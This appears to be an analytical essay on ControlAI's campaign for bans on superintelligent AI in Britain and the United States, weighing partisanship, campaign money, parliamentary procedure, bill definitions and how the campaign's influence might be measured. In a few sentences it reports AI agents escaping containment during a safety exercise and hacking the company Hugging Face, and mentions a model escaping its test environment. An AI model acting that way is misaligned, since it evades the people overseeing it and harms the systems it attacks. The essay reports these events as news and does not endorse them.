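Views of AI companies have already started to follow party lines. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. But a public fight with a party's leader evidently doesn't always divide voters, since the gap for Anthropic was only 1 point even after it had infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards on its technology.

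Republican voters may also be slow to follow their leaders on this subject in particular. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which people followed their party much less when they learned that it took its position because of lobbyists and donors. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in those states prefer candidates who would regulate AI companies. The institute is conservative, so its findings carry more weight with Republicans than ControlAI's would, but it is not a neutral pollster because it supports AI regulation.

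### Campaign money

AI companies and investors prepared to spend heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, had more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It planned to support candidates of either party who oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which helps candidates of either party who favor safeguards.

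Money like this can create opposition to regulation in both parties at once, and having a Republican partner does not protect a member from it. Its effect on election results is hard to measure, because political funds tend to back candidates who would win anyway, and an advertisement paid for by AI investors may attack a candidate over an unrelated issue. To judge the effect on candidates who favored regulation, a researcher would need to compare them with similar candidates in similar districts whom the funds ignored, and there may be too few in either group to learn much. The threat of spending may matter more than its effect on results, since a member deciding whether to call for a ban can be deterred just by believing that someone might spend $2 million against them. Robison's findings suggest that members could respond by telling voters who paid.

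### Keeping a list balanced without slowing it down

The most direct way to prevent backlash is to recruit in pairs. Citizens Climate Lobby, an American advocacy group, had members of Congress join its climate group one Democrat and one Republican at a time. When its volunteers met one Republican, they thanked him for his service in Iraq before mentioning the climate, and he signed on. Congress still has not put a price on carbon, though. Pairing is also slow. If 60 Democrats and 6 Republicans are willing to join, only 12 people can, and 54 Democrats have to wait. Pairing therefore makes more sense for a bill's few sponsors than for a list meant to look long. According to lgonza and the co-author, the British amendment on emergency shutdowns gained sponsors without pairing them, and they came from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru.

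A campaign could let everyone sign but publish names in proportion to each party's seats. With three Conservative MPs, ControlAI could then have shown only about 10 of its 25 Labour MPs. It would have hidden 15 people who were willing to speak, and a reporter who found out could fairly call the list misleading. Publishing every name but featuring a balanced group has much smaller drawbacks. ControlAI shows two Conservatives, two Labour politicians, a crossbencher and a Plaid Cymru MP at the top of its page and lists everyone else below, so it doesn't have to delay publishing any name. News coverage is harder to balance because reporters decide whom to call.

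Messengers from outside politics could help too. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports a poll of voters on statements by five public figures. Voters agreed most with Pope Leo, followed by Hawley, and least with the investor Marc Andreessen. The statements differed, so the results reflect the message as much as the messenger. The Pope's asked AI's builders to cultivate moral discernment, which is easy to agree with, and Hawley's accused AI of working against "the working man". Neither mentioned extinction. ControlAI's strategy needs concern about extinction to become more visible, and a trusted messenger who talks about something else only makes concern about AI in general more visible.

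Messages that test well have the same problem. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which one story worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. It began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an AI model that escaped its test environment, and only then turned to future catastrophes. A lawmaker could tell the whole story in ten minutes, but would probably not get past jobs in ten seconds on television.

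The last option is to publish nothing until enough lawmakers from each party have signed. This adds a condition to the quorum idea, and it protects the first three Republicans, who most need protection, because they would appear together. But it also gives the slower party control of the timetable, and news can make the wait pointless. No campaign could have asked the Democrats who spoke out after Coxon's warning to hold off until more Republicans were ready.

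For an American list, I would wait for perhaps five Republicans before launching, then publish every name as it arrived, in order of signing. Five is a guess, but it is enough that no Republican would be the only one, and few enough to find in months rather than years. In Britain the list is already public, and the obvious people to approach next are Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs. The Conservative peers who have signed could introduce ControlAI's staff to many of the Conservative MPs, and probably know better than the staff which of them are worried.

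## Getting from acknowledgment to a ban, and measuring the campaign's part

Even if the Conservative peers win over enough colleagues for ControlAI's list to reach 200 names, Britain would still be a long way from a ban. A ban would require finding parliamentary time for a bill, writing a definition that a court can apply, winning a majority, running inspections and persuading other countries to stop too. A long list can help win the majority, but it does little for the other steps.

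### Finding the time and the votes

Alex Sobel introduced his bill on September 8, 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which, as Stan explains, lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law but doesn't guarantee a debate. Backbenchers' bills are debated on a few Fridays each session, and those of the MPs who won the ballot go first. A bill still waiting at the end of the day can move forward only if nobody objects, so a single MP can stop it. The next stage of Sobel's bill was scheduled for November 13, but getting a date is easy. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills just to raise awareness.

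Even a bill near the front of the queue can fail, because opponents can keep talking until the sitting ends unless at least 100 MPs vote to close the debate. ControlAI's list had 44 MPs in May, and many MPs spend Fridays in their constituencies.

Beating the government in a vote is harder still. In one vote on the government bill that Sobel had tried to amend, MPs rejected a register of states that threaten Britain's cybersecurity by 258 votes to 151, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. At that turnout, 54 MPs would have had to switch sides to reverse the result. Even if all 25 Labour MPs on ControlAI's list had been among the 258 and had switched, the government would still have won by 57. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would also struggle to get all of those 151 votes, since many presumably came from Conservatives,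 and only three Conservative MPs have signed.

Backbenchers sometimes get major bills through the Commons. In June 2025, MPs approved Kim Leadbeater's assisted dying bill by 314 votes to 291. But Leadbeater had come first in the ballot, and the government stayed neutral and gave its MPs a free vote. ControlAI might find it easier to persuade ministers to stay neutral than to win them over. Ministers were not neutral about Sobel's bill, though Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that they were "exploring" narrower measures against threats to national security.

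About half of ControlAI's signers at Westminster are peers, who can introduce bills but cannot make the Commons pass them. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26*, a peer's own bill advances in the Commons only if MPs let it through unanimously and without debate. Peers have more influence when they amend a government bill, because MPs must then respond. In 2025, peers repeatedly amended a data bill to protect copyright holders from AI companies. The Commons rejected the changes each time, and the peers eventually gave way.

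The most likely route to a British ban is therefore a government bill, and ministers are short of time too. In LabourList, a supporter of the campaign blamed "competing priorities" for Labour's failure to deliver the AI bill it had promised. When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister pointed to a planned bill on regulation for growth. By October the government was still struggling to agree on how far its AI rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

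The American ban has further to go. It needs a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 senators in practice, and the president's signature. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the president has resisted calls for more oversight. A committee normally has to take the bill up first. In March 2026, Sanders had already proposed a halt to building data centers, and that bill went straight to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Congress, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). The ban will lapse if Congress has not passed it by January 3, 2027, and Sanders and Casar would then have to introduce it again.

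### What the two bans would forbid

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the American bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

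Cappelletti reported the first part as a ban on systems that exceed human ability, but the bill's word "match" makes it much broader. Today's leading models already match most people at many mental tasks. Whether they would be illegal depends on whom a court compares them with and how many tasks make up a "broad range". Reason, a libertarian magazine, raised this problem in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits. Since some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, a cautious company would assume the law covered its products.

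The sponsors may not mind a broad definition, because their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The ban is permanent, though, so if Reason is right, models that people use every day could still be illegal after the pause ended. In November 2026 Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would avoid comparing AI with human ability, but it does not answer the criticism of the original definition.

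ControlAI's published draft for Britain, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, also avoids the comparison. It covers AI systems that could seriously damage national security because they can overcome or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill would allow a system that outperformed every mathematician but could do nothing else.

| | American bill | ControlAI's draft for Britain |
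|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | Matching or exceeding people across a broad range of tasks, or being able to disempower humanity | Being able to damage national security by overcoming the authorities |
| Limits on less capable AI | A ban on precursor traits and a temporary pause on advanced development | A ban on automated AI research and restrictions on improving certain skills |
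| Longest prison sentence | 20 years | Life |
| Other countries | The US must pursue international agreements | The home secretary must seek a worldwide prohibition |

The British draft affects ordinary AI development through its list of precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction. A developer could be guilty through recklessness as well as intent, and a court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence if the developer's work had materially improved one of these skills. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking, so a company that released an improved coding assistant might have to show it had taken proper care, for instance by following official precautions on filtering its training data. Reason's objection applies less strongly to this draft, which would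 affect future upgrades more than existing products.

The draft would also make it a crime to work toward AI that does a substantial part of AI research without a person approving each important stage in advance. Companies already use AI to build their next models. A company could try to comply by having an employee approve every stage without reading the details, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough.

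Some of the draft's problems are simple mistakes. The clause on penalties for ignoring the official precautions refers to subsection 13(7), which requires the home secretary to review an assessment, instead of subsection 13(9), which contains the offense. The error is there even though a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, helped with the draft, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

Enforcement would be strong inside Britain. Inspectors could enter a company's offices and test its models without letting the company watch, and the home secretary could order dangerous work to stop for six months at a time. However, work done wholly abroad would remain legal. The law would reach London-based Google DeepMind, but OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in the US. The law would take effect three months after being passed, whether or not any other country had agreed to stop.

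### When fear leads to a race

A minister who accepts that superintelligence could overpower an army may decide that Britain's allies must build it first. Suppose a government scores the outcomes as −100 if superintelligence escapes control, whoever builds it; −40 if a rival builds one the rival can control; +20 if the government builds one it can control; and 0 if nobody builds one. If the government races, someone is certain to build superintelligence, and each side is equally likely to be first.

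If the government thinks its rival has a 90 percent chance of succeeding even if the government itself stops, racing looks better unless the chance of losing control is above about 72 percent. If it puts the rival's chance at 50 percent, stopping looks better once the chance of losing control is above about 17 percent. A briefing that raised a minister's estimate of the danger from 5 to 50 percent would reverse the decision in the second case but not the first. Campaigners therefore have to persuade governments both that the danger is real and that their rivals might stop. This favors the later version of ControlAI's plan, in which governments seek an international prohibition from the start.

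A country with no chance of building superintelligence first does better by stopping, as long as this makes anyone else even slightly less likely to build it. That may be why a ban has attracted more support in the British and Canadian parliaments than in Congress, though the countries differ in many other ways. It also means the governments easiest to persuade are those whose decisions matter least, unless they can influence the US and China.

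In one well-known case, a warning led to a race. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build an atomic bomb, and the US went on to build one. There is less evidence of warnings having this effect with AI. In September 2026 Donald Trump answered warnings about extinction with "We're leading China in AI", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). But Trump was playing down the danger, so this is not an example of a leader who accepted the warning and sped up because of it.

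Pinsent Masons reported that Sobel told the Commons superintelligence would be a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres", but some signers of the British statement may still want an ally to have it. Campaign staff could check for this by asking each signer, "Would we be safer if the Americans built it first?" A signer who says yes understands the danger differently from the campaign.

### What Burnham proposed instead of a ban

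On November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham told MPs on the Commons Liaison Committee that AI was nearing the point where it could improve itself without human direction. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

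Burnham wants the G20 to agree on four principles during Britain's presidency in 2027, in what he calls a Manchester Compact. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the principles are that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should be used for good and kept out of the wrong hands. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

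None of this forbids building superintelligence. The first principle might amount to a ban if developers had to prove they could control a system before training it, but Burnham did not propose such a rule. His statement does not include a British AI bill either. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that he wants international principles to come first.

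There is a reasonable case for that order, because a British law would leave most of the leading companies' work untouched, and a government that might otherwise race needs some assurance about its rivals. But the G20 includes the US, China and Russia, any of which can delay an agreement, so Britain could wait years for all three. A British law would give other countries a text to copy and show that at least one government was willing to accept the drawbacks. Burnham could address this by setting a date after which Britain will legislate with or without the others.

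So far, acknowledgment at the top of the British government has led to a declaration and a promise of more oversight. This was always a possible outcome, since the campaign's statement calls only for regulation, and Burnham has not yet offered even regulation.

### What signers did before and after signing

A signature might encourage an MP to do more, or it might be the last thing the MP does on the subject. The most visible supporters have done a good deal. Ben Lake, for example, had already spoken about superintelligence, and in autumn 2026 he obtained a Commons debate. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) called it the first on the subject. MPs had debated AI safety in December 2025, but in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025).

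ControlAI backed Sobel's shutdown amendment, as Computer Weekly confirmed. In July 2026 Sobel wrote that he had joined the 125 parliamentarians on ControlAI's list and called for AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency. He introduced the bill for a ban in September. By then he had been working with ControlAI's staff on legal texts for some time, which probably did more to produce the bill than his signature did.

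In February 2026, Luciana Berger asked ministers in the Lords when they expected superintelligence and what it would do to Britain. A few days earlier, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath had opened a debate on an international moratorium by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In a speech on January 8, also on Parallel Parliament, Lord Fairfax named extinction among the risks and feared that Britain might have only about five years to act.

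These people are known because they were active. When the commenter on Alfour's post looked up five signers, only Lake had said anything about superintelligence. A fairer study would choose 20 signers at random, find out when each one signed, and count their speeches, questions and amendments on losing control of AI in the year before and the year after. It would make the same counts for 20 non-signers similar in party, seniority and earlier interest in AI.

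Suppose the signers went from an average of 0.2 such contributions a year to 1.0, and the others went from 0.1 to 0.5. The signers' average rose by 0.8, but the average among those who never signed also rose by 0.4, so signing can account for at most about half of the signers' increase. Even half may be too high, since some signers may have signed because they were already becoming interested. Hansard is searchable, so one person could count the contributions in a week or two if ControlAI supplied the dates.

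Votes would be the best evidence, but there are hardly any. Short debates in the Lords and debates in Westminster Hall end without a vote. A campaign that wants to know how its signers vote will have to get MPs to vote on an amendment to a government bill, even if it expects to lose.

### Separating the campaign from the news

ControlAI says it drafted Sobel's bill, worked with him on the amendment and prompted two debates in the Lords. The evidence for these claims is fairly good. Pinsent Masons and MLex both name ControlAI as the bill's author, and Hunt's thanks support its account of one debate. ControlAI also announced that lawmakers would introduce its bill before one did. Parliament would very likely have talked less about superintelligence without the campaign.

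It is much harder to tell whether the talk changed government policy, though the government's language certainly changed. On January 26, 2026, the government told Lord Hunt that people still disagreed about what superintelligence meant and whether anyone could achieve it. A week later, a minister told Berger that some experts thought AI could overtake people by 2030, as Parallel Parliament records. Ten months after that, the prime minister warned of a "dangerous tipping point".

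But the British list grew mainly before May, while the biggest change in language came after September. A lot else had happened by then, including a change of prime minister in Britain. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, and in November hackers apparently using AI attacked Britain's work and pensions department.

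The best evidence for the campaign's influence is timing. On September 11, more than 70 parliamentarians asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an agreement on superintelligence. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by September 22 he was planning to use it for a global agreement on AI. But Coxon's warning, which was in the news that month, could also explain the plan, as could a government's need for an agenda before chairing the G20. Suppose someone thinks such a letter had a 30 percent chance of influencing him, and that the plan was 80 percent likely if it did and 50 percent likely if it didn't. The announcement should then raise their estimate of the letter's influence only to about 41 percent.

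Burnham, the prime minister, said his intervention came from conversations with AI companies, the AI Security Institute and other leaders, according to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He said that even some people in the companies were worried and wanted governments to step in. Politicians prefer to credit experts rather than campaigners, so his account isn't conclusive. But it fits the wording of his official statement, which is built around recursive self-improvement, the term in the institute's letter, and does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". Byrne also says that a committee report from two weeks earlier contained many of the same principles, so Parliament may have influenced Burnham without ControlAI's list playing much part.

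The campaign's part in the American ban is even less clear. Sanders wanted to restrict AI before ControlAI had a bill in Parliament, his announcement cited the Hugging Face attack, and current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The American bill's definition is also quite different from the British one, so the sponsors evidently did not copy ControlAI's draft, though ControlAI's staff could have influenced them in other ways.

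Comparing Britain with Australia and Ireland, which have similar parliaments and get much the same AI news, would help show how much the campaign contributed. If ministers in those countries became just as worried during 2026 without a campaign of this kind, the news was probably the main cause. A larger change in Britain would be only moderate evidence that the campaign worked, because Britain also has its own testing institute, a leading AI company and the G20 presidency.

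Reactions to sudden news are another way to test the campaign's influence. If MPs whom ControlAI had briefed responded publicly to a resignation or an attack within days, while similar MPs who had never met its staff said nothing, the briefings made the news more effective. A campaign could matter in this way even if the news explained the timing of every statement. Finally, a researcher could ask for the papers that officials prepared before the G20 announcement and interview the people who wrote them. The interviews should begin with an open question about what changed the government's mind, before anyone mentions a list of signatures.

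### Results to look for in 2027

ControlAI can explain almost any delay by saying that lawmakers need more awareness. To make its strategy testable, it should state in advance what it expects to happen and by when. The thresholds below are matters of judgment, except for the figure of 100 MPs, which is how many it takes to end a debate on a Friday.

| Date | Encouraging result | Result that would count against the strategy |
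|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2027 | At least half of the letter's signatories have pressed ministers for a ban since Burnham's statement | Fewer than ten have |
| June 30, 2027 | The reintroduced American ban has Republican sponsors and a committee hearing | Only progressives support it |
| September 30, 2027 | 100 MPs, including 15 Conservatives, back a particular British bill | Fewer than 60 do, although the mild statement has gained names |
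| December 31, 2027 | The G20 agrees on a limit that a company could be caught breaking | It agrees only on principles, and Britain still has no bill |

None of these results would be conclusive alone. A trade dispute might prevent a G20 agreement, and a terrible accident might increase support for a ban. There would be strong reason to doubt the strategy if, by the end of 2027, several leaders had acknowledged the danger and the lists had doubled, but no government had proposed a binding limit. That combination would suggest that something other than lack of awareness holds governments back, contrary to ControlAI's main claim.

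The same table should apply to the comparison countries. If 100 Australian MPs backed a ban without any campaign, support from a similar number in Britain would be poor evidence that ControlAI's methods had worked, though it would still be good news for people who want a ban.

### More signatures after a prime minister has spoken

The list's first purpose was to make it safe for lawmakers to mention the danger. In Britain, Burnham has now done much of that. A Labour MP who publicly worries about losing control of AI is repeating the prime minister, and doesn't need the protection of 125 names to do so. Another name on the same mild statement is therefore worth less than it was a year ago.

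It still has some value. Burnham's successor may not share his concern, and having supporters in several parties gives some protection against that. Burnham also didn't go as far as mentioning extinction, so an MP who wants to use the word still needs other MPs to use it too.

ControlAI's British staff, though, would probably do more good by spending an hour with someone who has already signed than by spending it on a 126th signature. The 25 Labour MPs on the list could ask Burnham for a date for the AI bill that their party promised. If most of them would rather not ask, ControlAI should find that out before it recruits more people like them.
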